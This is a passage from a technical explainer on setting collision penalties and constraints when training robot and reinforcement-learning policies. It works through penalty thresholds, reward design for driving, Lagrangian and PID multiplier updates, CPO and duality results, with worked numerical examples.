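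The penalty must also stop once the rule is met. Without the $\max$, the term $w(0.30-x)$ keeps rewarding clearance beyond 0.30 m, and at $w = 1$ the path swings out to 0.60 m. Only $w = 0.4$ gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, criticise adding the constraint function itself to the loss with a fixed weight. In one of their examples, which minimises $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit, no weight works. The penalised solution is $\pi/2$ for weights under 1, which breaks the rule, and 0 for weights over 1, which obeys the rule but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. Their criticism excludes penalties that apply only to violations, such as the hinge.

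### Exact penalties in a partly trained network

Even when a penalty is exact, only the best solution to the penalised problem is guaranteed to obey the rule, and training a neural network may not find that solution. In the cosine example with a limit of 0.5, a linear hinge with $w = 2$ makes the penalised objective lowest at the permitted solution, $x \approx 0.52$, where it equals 0.87. But gradient descent starting at $x = 1.3$ moves away from that solution and stops at $\pi/2$, where the objective is 1.0 and $\sin x$ is twice the limit. A larger weight would make descent from this start reach the permitted solution, but in a network with millions of parameters, nobody knows in advance how large a weight each start needs.

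Training also moves in steps of finite size, and the slope of a linear penalty jumps at the boundary. In the clearance example with $w = 1$ and a step size of 0.01, a step from just above 0.30 m lowers $x$ by 4 mm, because only the task term has a slope there, while a step from just below raises it by 6 mm. As a result, $x$ keeps crossing the boundary and is below 0.30 m for about 40% of the steps, by up to 4 mm. Taking smaller steps makes these violations smaller but not less frequent.

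Wiedemann and colleagues call this behaviour "constraint drift" and measured how often it leaves violations. They trained networks to fit 100 noisy observations with a curve that had to keep rising, using a linear penalty on the slope at 200 points, and then tested the slope at 10,000 points. Although they let the step size fall to zero over the last 30% of training, only 2 of 100 trained networks had no violations. The violations were small. On average they covered 0.6% of the test points, against 24% without a penalty, and the worst one in each network averaged 0.0003, against 1.2. The required margin was only 0.000001, so a larger one might have prevented many of them.

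A second experiment supports their explanation. It had constraints to satisfy but no data to fit. The penalised network met the constraints within about 2,000 steps and then stopped changing, because there was no fitting error to pull it away from them. Their remedy trains a second network whose output always satisfies the rule, and pulls the first network's output towards it, even where the first already complies. The rule then held in all 100 runs of the curve-fitting test, though the fitting error rose slightly, from 0.092 to 0.096. These problems had only one or a few inputs and were far simpler than a robot policy.

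In practice, a heavier penalty weight doesn't always mean fewer collisions. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, simulated a car that had to cross a junction without meeting another car there. With fixed penalty weights of 1, 10 and 20, they counted 614, 32 and 81 collisions during training, each in 720 attempts. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 cut collisions by about 95%, but raising it from 10 to 20 more than doubled them. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

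### States that training never checked

A training loss is an average over the states in the training data. Statistical learning theory asks how far this average can be from the average over the whole distribution that produced the data. In the standard framework the gap is at most $\epsilon$, with probability $1-\delta$, once the number of samples $N$ satisfies

$$N \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

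where $C$ is a constant and $d$ measures how flexible the family of functions is. Cutting $\epsilon$ from 1% to 0.1% takes 100 times the data. With $d$ at a million, which is modest for a neural network, the fraction is already 10 billion for an $\epsilon$ of 1%. Bounds of this kind explain what data can establish in principle, but they're far too loose to certify a policy trained on 50 demonstrations.

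Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, point out that the classical bound for a penalised objective covers the sum of the task loss and the penalty, not the requirement itself. If the weight is 1 and the sum is 0.03, the collision cost could be anything from 0 to 0.03. They prove a stronger result for training that imposes the constraint directly. Even then, a requirement on an average holds only to within $\epsilon$, and a requirement on every case can fail on a set of cases with probability at most $\epsilon$.

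Those violations can be large. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example that translates easily to a robot. An arm should reach as close to 1 m as it can into a space whose free depth varies between 0 and 1 m, and it must use the same reach every time. Training on $N$ samples sets the reach to the smallest depth among them. The chance that the next space is shallower than that is $1/(N+1)$, or 0.1% after 999 samples.

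How far the arm then overreaches depends on the distribution of depths. If all depths are equally likely, the smallest of 1,000 samples is around 1 mm, close to zero, the only reach that is always safe. If shallow spaces are so rare that the probability of a depth below $x$ falls off like $e^{-1/x}$, the smallest of 1,000 samples is around 14 cm and the smallest of a million is around 7 cm, so a thousand times as much data only halves the worst overreach.

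The penalty can even be zero on every training state while violations remain between them. Wiedemann and colleagues saw this with a more flexible network and a fixed set of checking points. The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. With 10,000 fresh points at each training step, the worst violation under a penalty was about 0.002 for functions of two inputs and about 0.02 for functions of three. For a seven-joint arm, ten values per joint make 10 million poses, not counting different obstacle positions.

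All of these bounds assume that the policy meets situations from the same distribution as its training data, which is no longer true under distribution shift. Suppose a policy breaks the rule in 0.1% of training situations. If no situation is more than ten times as common in deployment as in training, the policy breaks the rule in at most 1% of deployment situations. If 5% of deployment situations could never have come up in training, the policy could break the rule in all of them and still satisfy the bound.

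A new building or a new kind of obstacle can cause such a shift, and so can the policy's own mistakes. If the expert always stayed 50 cm from the shelves, a policy that drifts to 20 cm gets camera images unlike any in the training data, and its low training loss gives no evidence about its next action.

### Small chances over many steps

Even a rate well below the 1% per step considered earlier adds up over a long run. At an independent 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

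$$1 - (1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63 .$$

At ten actions per second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds. For the risk over such a run to be 1%, the risk per step has to be about 1 in 100,000. For the risk over an eight-hour shift to be 1%, it has to be about 1 in 29 million.

Real violations are rarely independent, since a gripper that is too close now will probably still be too close a tenth of a second later. If violations come in bursts of ten steps, the same 0.1% rate affects only about 10% of runs instead of 63%. Both cases average one violating step per run, so a penalty that adds a fixed amount per violating step has the same average total in both.

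Polymenakos and colleagues tried to train directly on the probability of a safe run, which they approximated as the product of the probabilities of being safe at each step. They also tried the sum of those probabilities, which is simpler but can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy is certain to be safe at the first of two steps and has a 50% chance at the second, while another has a 74% chance at each. The first policy has the higher sum (1.5 against 1.48), but the second is more likely to finish safely because it has the higher product (0.55 against 0.50).

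In their junction simulation, the product led to an acceptable controller in all 32 trials, while the sum failed to do so in 6. The logarithm of the product failed in 4, although it has the same best solution as the product. The formula can evidently affect how hard the optimisation is, as well as which solution is best.

### States with no way out

Some states are already lost before any contact happens. A car travelling at speed $v$ with a maximum braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

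$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 10 m/s and 5 m/s² that is 10 m. If the collision cost starts 2 m from the obstacle, the car can be 9 m away with a cost of zero and no way to stop in time. If it brakes only when the cost begins, it hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s. The 2 m threshold is adequate only below about 4.5 m/s. Steering might still save the car, but not if a wall or another vehicle blocks the way.

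Such a state is called irrecoverable: no sequence of actions leads out of it without a collision. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, use the term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which a controller can avoid failure forever. Every state outside it is either a failure or irrecoverable. A cost that is meant to keep the car inside has to depend on speed as well as distance, for example

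$$c = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{v^2}{2a} + m - d\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle and $m$ a margin. With a margin of 2 m, this cost starts at 12 m for a car at 10 m/s. It relies on a correct value of $a$. On a wet road that halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 20 m.

A fixed threshold on time to collision is only a partial solution because the warning a car needs depends on its speed. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at deceleration $a$ needs $v/(2a)$ seconds. At 5 m/s² of braking, that is 1 second at 10 m/s and 2 seconds at 20 m/s. No such simple formula exists for a seven-joint arm moving near people, and Massiani and colleagues note that the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure can still be avoided, is rarely known accurately.

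A policy can learn by itself when to brake if its training objective covers enough of the future. In reinforcement learning, an action's value includes later penalties, so a penalty at impact also lowers the value of the actions that led to it. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is enough to make an optimal controller avoid every avoidable failure, assuming, among other things, a limit on how long failure can take once it is unavoidable. The proof leaves out approximation errors, so it doesn't cover a partly trained network. A loss on a short planned motion counts only collisions within that motion. If the plan covers the next half second, a car at 10 m/s gets no collision penalty for an obstacle more than 5 m ahead, and once the obstacle is within 5 m, the car can no longer stop in time.

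### Obstacles missing from the observation

The formulas so far use the true clearance, but a robot in use has only an estimate from its sensors. If its camera places an obstacle 15 cm too far away, a path with an estimated clearance of 30 cm has a penalty of zero but a true clearance of 15 cm. Delay has the same effect. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s and the position estimate is 0.2 seconds old, the person is 30 cm closer than estimated, which is the entire clearance the rule requires.

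A designer who knows the largest possible position error can add it to the margin. This doesn't help with an obstacle that is missing from the observation, such as a glass door or a child behind a parked van. The cost computed from that observation is zero, so increasing its weight has no effect. A hard constraint fails in the same way if it uses the same observation. The three levels of safety in the survey by Brunke and colleagues assume direct, though possibly noisy, measurements of the state, and the survey leaves out state estimation.

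In simulation, the designer can compute the cost from the true positions while the policy sees only the camera image. Training then penalises collisions with hidden obstacles, but the policy still has to act the same way whenever the image is the same. Return to the expert path at 0.10 m, and suppose that a hidden obstacle makes the 0.30 m rule apply on 1 pass in 100, with nothing in the image to show which pass it is. Averaged over all the passes, the objective is

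$$(x-0.10)^2 + \frac{w}{100}\max(0,\;0.30-x).$$

At $w = 1$, the best clearance is 0.105 m. Reaching 0.30 m requires a weight of 40 instead of 0.4, and the policy then takes the wider path on all 100 passes, including the 99 with nothing to avoid.

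## Setting the collision penalty in reinforcement learning

In the clearance examples, a designer could calculate the weight that holds the path at 0.30 m. Nobody can do that for a neural network trained by trial and error, so the designer has to choose the collision penalty another way. If the penalty is too small, the policy can get more reward by crashing than by avoiding collisions, and if it is too large, training can stall before the policy learns the task.

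### Penalties that are large enough

In theory, the collision penalty can't be set too high. Massiani and colleagues proved that an optimal controller avoids failure if a large enough finite penalty $p$ is subtracted from its reward once, when the robot reaches a failure state. For any $p$ above a threshold $p^*$, the optimal controller also earns as much task reward as any safe controller can. Raising $p$ further has no effect, because a controller that avoids failure doesn't incur the penalty.

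The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that an action always has the same result in the same state, and that there is a limit, written $T_f$ here, on how long an unavoidable failure can take.

The threshold can be high because it grows roughly as $e^{T_f/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the time scale of the discount. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 per second until it reaches the far end, but a badly designed reward gives it 1 per second while it falls. Take a shelf 1 m long, a speed of 0.2 m/s and $\tau = 1$ second. If the fall lasts 1 second, the penalty for hitting the ground must exceed 4.4. If it lasts 5 seconds, the penalty must exceed 295, because discounting makes it about 150 times smaller when valued from the moment the robot steps off. Applying the penalty at the ledge and ending the run there would lower the threshold to about 1.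 Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earlier of two linked unsafe states.

The task reward affects the threshold too. For a simulated satellite that had to avoid crashing or drifting out of range, any penalty above zero was enough when it was rewarded only for reaching the target orbit. When it was rewarded for being near the target height at any speed, the threshold rose to 111, because it could collect reward while moving too fast to avoid failure. When the reward was reduced for high speed and thruster use, the threshold was 136, because some safe states became less rewarding than states where failure was unavoidable.

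Calculating $p^*$ requires $T_f$ and the value of the worst safe state, and a designer often can't obtain either. The paper leaves open whether a finite penalty is also enough for a neural-network policy, because changing a network's estimate for an unsafe state also changes its estimates for safe ones. A designer could pick an enormous penalty to be sure it is sufficient, but *CSPO* (2026) warns that large penalties can make the training gradients noisier and the policy too cautious.

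### An explicit bound

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a sufficient penalty from quantities that are easier to estimate. They also assume deterministic dynamics. In their setting, a robot that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives $-C$ at every step. Rewards elsewhere lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and $H$ is the largest number of steps from an irrecoverable state to the violation.

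Suppose an action leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state. At best, the robot earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps and then pays $C$ forever, for a discounted total of

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

After a safe action, the robot can stay safe forever and earn at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is certain to be better if the first total is below the second. Multiplying both by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives

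$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, $C$ must exceed 0.106 for $H = 10$ and 1.73 for $H = 100$. These values look small because the penalty applies at every step. The equivalent one-time penalty is $C/(1-\gamma)$, or 10.6 and 173.

Since $H$ counts steps, the bound on $C$ depends on how often the policy acts. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 2 seconds to stop from its top speed of 10 m/s, so at ten actions per second $H$ is 20 and the bound is 0.22. At 100 actions per second, $H$ is 200 and the bound rises to 6.5. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999, so that the discount covers the same number of seconds, brings the bound back to 0.22.

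The required collision penalty also depends on the zero point of the reward. If rewards run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, the bound for $H = 10$ rises from 0.106 to 1.106. A designer who gives a negative reward at every step to make the robot finish sooner therefore has to raise the collision penalty too.

Thomas and colleagues based an algorithm on the bound. It learns a model of the robot's dynamics, simulates ten steps ahead from states the robot has visited, and recalculates $C$ from the rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots that had to run forward without falling over or, for one robot, touching its head to the ground. The algorithm achieved similar or better returns than several methods that learn no model, with far fewer violations. When they fixed $C$ by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower gains in reward.

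The robots still fell during training, because the algorithm can't avoid a fall until it has learned to predict one. The true $H$ was unknown, so Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps and kept 10 because it worked slightly better. They also proved a guarantee for a version that plans for the worst prediction among several models, but in practice they used the average because planning for the worst seemed to discourage exploration.

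### Dynamics with unavoidable risk

When a wheel can slip or a person can step out without warning, every policy that does the task may carry some risk of collision. The penalty then determines how heavily that risk counts against the reward for doing the task.

A collision penalty can't reliably produce a chosen failure rate. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, a robot either waits, which earns nothing, or takes an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. With a discount factor of 0.1, the best policy always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions scores the same, so a designer willing to accept failure on 10% of runs can't set a penalty that singles out the policy with that rate.

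Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics, in which the policy should always prefer an action whose risk is below some threshold to one whose risk is above it. But when rewards range from 0 to 1, no positive penalty satisfies the condition they derive, because two actions on opposite sides of the threshold can have risks so close that a small difference in task reward decides between them.

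Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, bring the size of that gap into the formula. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as it can be, even if that is well above zero. Their "Minmax penalty" is

$$\bar r = \min\left\{r_{\min},\; (r_{\min}-r_{\max})\frac{D}{\kappa}\right\},$$

and they prove that the best policy is safe if the reward for entering an unsafe state is below $\bar r$. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability $\kappa$ is the smallest difference that switching policies makes to the chance of finishing safely. (Policies that are equally safe have to be left out of this comparison, or $\kappa$ would be zero in almost any task.)

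For example, suppose rewards range from −0.1 to 1 and $D$ is 50. In a deterministic task, $\kappa$ is 1 and $\bar r$ is −55. If some pair of policies differs by only 10 percentage points in its chance of finishing safely, $\bar r$ is −550, because a smaller difference in risk requires a larger penalty to outweigh the same difference in task reward.

The paper also claims that any milder penalty leaves the best policy unsafe, which is too strong. Suppose one door leads to a goal worth 1 and another to a hazard, and rewards run from 0 to 1. The formula gives a penalty of −1, but a policy that maximises reward picks the goal even with a penalty of only −0.5.

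$D$ and $\kappa$ are impractical to measure, so the algorithm replaces the formula with a running estimate. It sets the reward for a collision to the lowest value the network has predicted for any state minus the highest. In a small grid world with lava, where a random move sometimes replaced the agent's chosen one, the learned penalty grew as random moves became more frequent. The failure rate still rose, because the agent started next to the lava.

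A harder test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among hazards, with any collision ending the run. A standard algorithm and two methods that impose a cost limit all learned short, risky routes and failed often. The learned penalty greatly reduced failures but also lowered returns. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that their method treats all unsafe states as equally bad, so breaking a vase counts the same as hitting a baby. It also applies only to violations that end the run. The framework assumes that a policy that never finishes has an unlimited cost, which rules out standing still forever as a way to avoid collisions, although many robots do have that option.

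### How much risk driving rewards accept

Comparing a crash with staying put is a simple way to test a reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to nine published papers on learned driving for which enough detail was available, some of it through correspondence with the researchers. For each paper, it compared the total reward of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher total.

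When a policy is rewarded for progress, crashing can easily score higher than staying safe. If a car gains 1 for every 100 m and loses 3 for a crash, crashing halfway along a 1 km route scores $5 - 3 = 2$, while staying parked scores 0. Penalties for waiting can have the same effect. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car blocked by a stationary obstacle, which may score higher by crashing than by continuing to wait. If the penalty is 0.1 per step for waiting and 10 for a crash, crashing at once scores higher than waiting more than 100 steps.

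The other two reward functions ranked parking above a certain crash, so Knox and colleagues asked how large a chance of crashing each one would accept. Let $G$ be the total reward of a trip and $p$ the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G_{\text{idle}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself happens half a route in. The distance driven per collision is therefore

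$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right) \times \text{route length}.$$

Suppose a trip on a 1 km route earns a total reward of +10 if it succeeds and −100 if it ends in a crash, while staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked score equally when $0 = 10p - 100(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success. This gives $p = 10/11$, or ten successful trips per crash, which is one collision every 10.5 km. A car that crashes every 11 km therefore scores higher than one that stays parked, even though the penalty is ten times the reward for success. Raising the break-even point to 100,000 km between collisions would require a total of about −1,000,000 for a trip that ends in a crash.

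Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would tolerate a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16–17-year-old driver in the United States. The figure for drunk teenagers is a rough estimate, the crash rate of that age group multiplied by 37, but it is very unlikely to be wrong by enough to close the gap. One of the nine papers concerned a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also added up rewards without a discount, whereas nearly all the papers used one in training. Their result describes what the rewards encourage, and the trained cars may have crashed more or less often.

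Lenient collision penalties are still in use. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator and benchmark for ship navigation, uses a training reward of +10 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −2.5 for leaving the region, plus smaller terms for distance to the goal and for clearance. If a collision ends the trip and the smaller terms are ignored, a ship that collides on ten trips out of 11 and reaches the goal on the other breaks even with one that stays put. With the benchmark's discount factor of 0.99 and a trip of 100 steps, the ship has to succeed on about one trip in seven to break even. The clearance term makes the full reward somewhat stricter, and a ship that stays put in traffic isn't necessarily safe, so the comparison is less clear-cut than with a parked car.

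### Policies that refuse to move

Such lenient numbers have a practical reason. A policy at the start of training crashes constantly, and a severe penalty can teach it that the best thing to do is nothing. The same 1 km route, with +10 for success and 0 for staying parked, shows how harsh the score for a crash can be before driving becomes worse than not moving:

| Trips that end in a crash | Crash score at which driving breaks even | Distance per collision |
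|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | −10 | 1.5 km |
| 1 in 5 | −40 | 4.5 km |
| 1 in 100 | −990 | 99.5 km |
| 1 in 10,000 | −99,990 | about 10,000 km |

Suppose the designer wants at most one crash in 10,000 trips and sets the score for a crash to −99,990 from the start. Early in training, a controller that crashes on half its trips averages about −50,000 per trip, so any change that makes it drive less improves its score. Once it stops driving, it gathers no more driving experience and can't learn that careful driving would score higher. The theorem of Massiani and colleagues still holds, since the optimal controller would drive safely, but training never reaches that controller.

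Refusing to move can also be the correct solution to the problem as posed. If the dynamics are random and every policy that drives crashes on at least 1 trip in 1,000, then any crash score below −9,990 makes staying parked optimal. Changing the training procedure won't fix that, so the designer has to accept more risk, improve the car or leave it parked.

If the problem is only in training, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision weight and raising it gradually to its true value as the policy improves. In the table, that means moving down the middle column no faster than the crash rate falls. Training ends on the intended reward, so the smaller early weight doesn't change which policy is best. They also suggest starting from a policy that is already competent. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for the penalty methods it compared against,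 with penalties of 1 and 1,000. Its simulated quadrotor started with a policy already trained to follow a path without any penalty, partly to avoid poor early exploration.

Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025), in *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simple schedule for the collision penalty. Their robot had to find an indoor object, such as a book or a potted plant, using camera images. The penalty was zero for the first million training episodes and 0.5 per collision for the next two million. The full method also trained a second network in the first stage to predict whether moving forward would cause a collision, and gave that prediction to the policy in the second stage. A run counted as a success only if the robot reached the object without touching anything.

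| Training | Success in simulation | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No collision penalty | 60.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Penalty from the start | 61.2% | 1 of 15 |
| Penalty in the second stage only | 63.3% | 4 of 15 |
| Second-stage penalty and collision prediction | 65.3% | 12 of 15 |

On the real robot, a penalty from the start was barely better than no penalty. Wang and colleagues report that this policy oscillated near obstacles, and suggest that penalties alone may make a policy too cautious. The evidence for the schedule is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between 1 and 4 successes in 15 could be chance, and in simulation the penalty from the start was 0.1, not 0.5, so the penalties differed in size as well as timing. The jump to 12 is too large to be chance, but the full system used a laser scanner to sense collisions on the real robot, and better information about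 obstacles could explain much of the gain.

### Ending the run after a collision

A designer also has to decide whether a collision ends the run, which can matter as much as the size of the collision penalty. If every step carries a penalty, a crash that ends the run avoids the penalties for all later steps, so the policy can learn to crash.

This may have happened in preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a goal among pillars. The reward subtracted the distance to the goal and a fixed time penalty at every step. When collisions ended the run, a policy without an extra reward term for keeping away from the pillars collapsed to a 100% collision rate during training. The paper treats this as a failure to learn and doesn't test the cause. In the main experiments, the arm could pass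 through the pillars, with a penalty of 0.2 per step.

If the run continues after a collision, later rewards can make up for the penalty. *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?* (2026) avoids this for a navigating robot without stopping the simulation at the first collision. When the robot hits something, the algorithm records the action as if the run had ended there, so the action's estimated value includes the penalty and nothing after it. The simulation continues from the point of contact until the robot reaches a set number of collisions. Because the robot doesn't return to the start after each collision, it gets more practice in the cramped places where it tends to crash.

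One system can need different penalties for different kinds of collision. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several drones chase another drone and try to catch it in a net. If a pursuer's body touches the target, the pursuer incurs a continuous penalty and the run continues, so that the drones gradually learn to avoid contact while still concentrating on the catch. Collisions between pursuers end the run and incur a large penalty, because the drones were slower to learn to spread out when the penalties were mild.

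### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers make these choices by trial and error. Knox and colleagues heard from the researchers behind eight driving papers, all of whom had adjusted their rewards by hand until the trained policy looked satisfactory. Weights found this way may suit only the learning algorithm, training time and scenarios used for tuning. They also bias later comparisons in favour of the algorithm used to tune them.

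A weight can't simply be reused in another project either, because its effect depends on the scale of the collision cost. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) confirmed this in a grid world with holes, where it needed a larger weight to get similar behaviour after lowering the cost of falling into a hole. Similarly, a designer who switches a hinge cost from centimetres to metres has to multiply the weight by 100 to keep the same penalty. Weights that adjust automatically during training still need some tuning. *OSIL* (2026) found that an adaptive weight gave safer policies than a fixed one but remained sensitive to its own setting.

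Knox and colleagues recommend writing down the true reward separately, with a defensible penalty for a collision, and using it to score the finished policy. They recommend tuning only the extra terms that help the policy learn. This separation matters for *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026), which chose its penalties by success rate in simulation, settling on 4 for hitting a wall, 3 for a pedestrian and 2 for an obstacle. Those values may well help the robot learn to walk down a corridor, but as a measure of harm they would make hitting a pedestrian less serious than hitting a wall.

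## Training to a collision budget

Designers who tune a penalty weight by hand are trying to reach an acceptable collision rate. They can instead set a limit on collisions and let the training algorithm find the weight. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) recommends this because no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right weight before training starts.

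The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the environment returns a cost as well as a reward, and the designer picks a limit $d$. Training then looks for

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected sum of rewards over a run and $J_c$ is the expected sum of costs. If every step in contact with an obstacle costs 1 and there is no discount, $d = 2$ allows an average of two contact steps per run.

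### From a limit to a multiplier

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the limit in one expression:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

For any fixed policy, we can minimise $L$ over $\lambda$. If the policy exceeds the limit, $L$ falls without bound as $\lambda$ grows. If it respects the limit, the minimum is $J_r$, at $\lambda = 0$. Maximising this minimum over policies therefore gives the original constrained problem.

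Training algorithms reverse the order and search for the $\lambda$ that minimises $\max_\pi L$. With $\lambda$ fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so what remains is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. That is the fixed penalty again, except that $\lambda$ is now a multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. The slope of $L$ in $\lambda$ is $d - J_c$, so moving downhill means raising $\lambda$ when the cost is above the limit. The loop is:

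1. Run the current policy several times and record the rewards and costs.
2. Average the total cost per run to get an estimate $\hat J_c$.
3. Set $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha(\hat J_c - d)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.
4. Update the policy with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$, and go back to step 1.

Suppose $d = 2$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and the multiplier starts at 0. If the average cost is 12, then 6, then 1, the updates are:

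| Update | Average cost | Cost minus limit | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 0 + 0.50 = 0.50 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 |

### Oscillation and PID control

By the third update the cost is below the limit, but the multiplier is still higher than it was after the first. The multiplier adds up past excesses over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The policy then becomes more cautious than it needs to be, the multiplier slowly falls, and the cost climbs past the limit again before the multiplier starts to rise.

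A simple model shows the pattern. Let $e = J_c - d$, and suppose the cost falls at a rate proportional to how far $\lambda$ exceeds $\lambda^*$, the value that would hold it steady. Then

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -k(\lambda - \lambda^*), \quad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \alpha e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d^2e}{dt^2} = -k\alpha\, e .$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so the cost swings around the limit forever. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the swings slower but doesn't remove them. Real training is less regular, and the swings may die out.

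Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set the multiplier with a PID controller, the kind that many cruise-control systems use to hold a car at a set speed:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; K_P\, e + K_I \sum e + K_D \max(0,\, e - e_{\text{previous}})\Big).$$

The ordinary update is essentially the middle term alone. The $K_P$ term responds to the current excess and acts as friction in the spring model. The $K_D$ term raises the multiplier when the cost is increasing, even if the cost is still below the limit.

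With all three gains at 0.05, the costs in the table would give multipliers of 1.00, 0.90 and 0.60. The multiplier starts to fall at the second update, when the cost is still three times the limit. If the cost then jumped from 1 to 5, the multiplier would rise to 1.15, compared with 0.80 under the ordinary rule. However, the designer has three gains to tune, and noise in the cost estimate affects the policy more directly.

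### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel introduced in 2017, calculates a new penalty weight at every update instead of adjusting the old one. If $\Delta$ is the change in the policy's parameters, CPO solves

$$\max_\Delta \; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) - d + b^\top \Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12 \Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta .$$

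Here $g$ and $b$ are the estimated slopes of the reward and the cost. The last condition defines a trust region, which limits how much the policy's action probabilities can change, as measured using the matrix $H$. This limit is needed because the slopes are only reliable for small changes.

Suppose the cost is 23, the limit is 25, and moving one unit in the best direction for reward adds 8 to the cost. The policy can move only 0.25 units that way, even if the trust region allows 0.5. If the policy has many parameters, CPO can also move in directions that raise the reward without raising the cost. If no step inside the trust region would meet the limit, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce the cost.

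The 2017 paper proves a bound on the cost of the next policy:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from using the new policy for one step instead of the old one. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, the bound is $d + 140$. But if no step costs more than 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out. It becomes informative when $\epsilon_c$ is tiny. At 0.001, the allowance above $d$ is 1.4.

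The proof also assumes exact expectations and an exact solution to the trust-region problem, but the algorithm estimates slopes from samples. Because the bound applies to expected cost, it doesn't limit the cost of any single run.

### The zero duality gap

Minimising over $\lambda$ last instead of first can change the answer to a constrained problem, and the difference between the two answers is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit.

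The result holds because policies can be mixed. Suppose one policy has an average reward of 10 and an average cost of 4, while another has an average reward of 6 and a cost of 0. Choosing between them by coin toss before each run gives an average reward of 8 and an average cost of 2, and a single randomised policy can match those averages. The achievable pairs of reward and cost therefore form a convex set, and for any such limit there is a multiplier at which the best permitted policy maximises $L$.

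The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them, and averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. For networks, the paper proves that the gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. This result concerns the best achievable values, but training may not find the best network for a given multiplier.

Even the right multiplier may not determine a safe policy. In an example by Massiani and colleagues, a robot either waits or takes an action that leads to failure, and at one particular penalty every mixture of these choices gets the same score. If the limit allows failure on 10% of runs, that penalty is also the right multiplier, so training can alternate between networks that always wait and networks that always fail. The failure rate averaged over training may be 10%, but a network saved during a failing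 phase fails on every run.

### What an average hides

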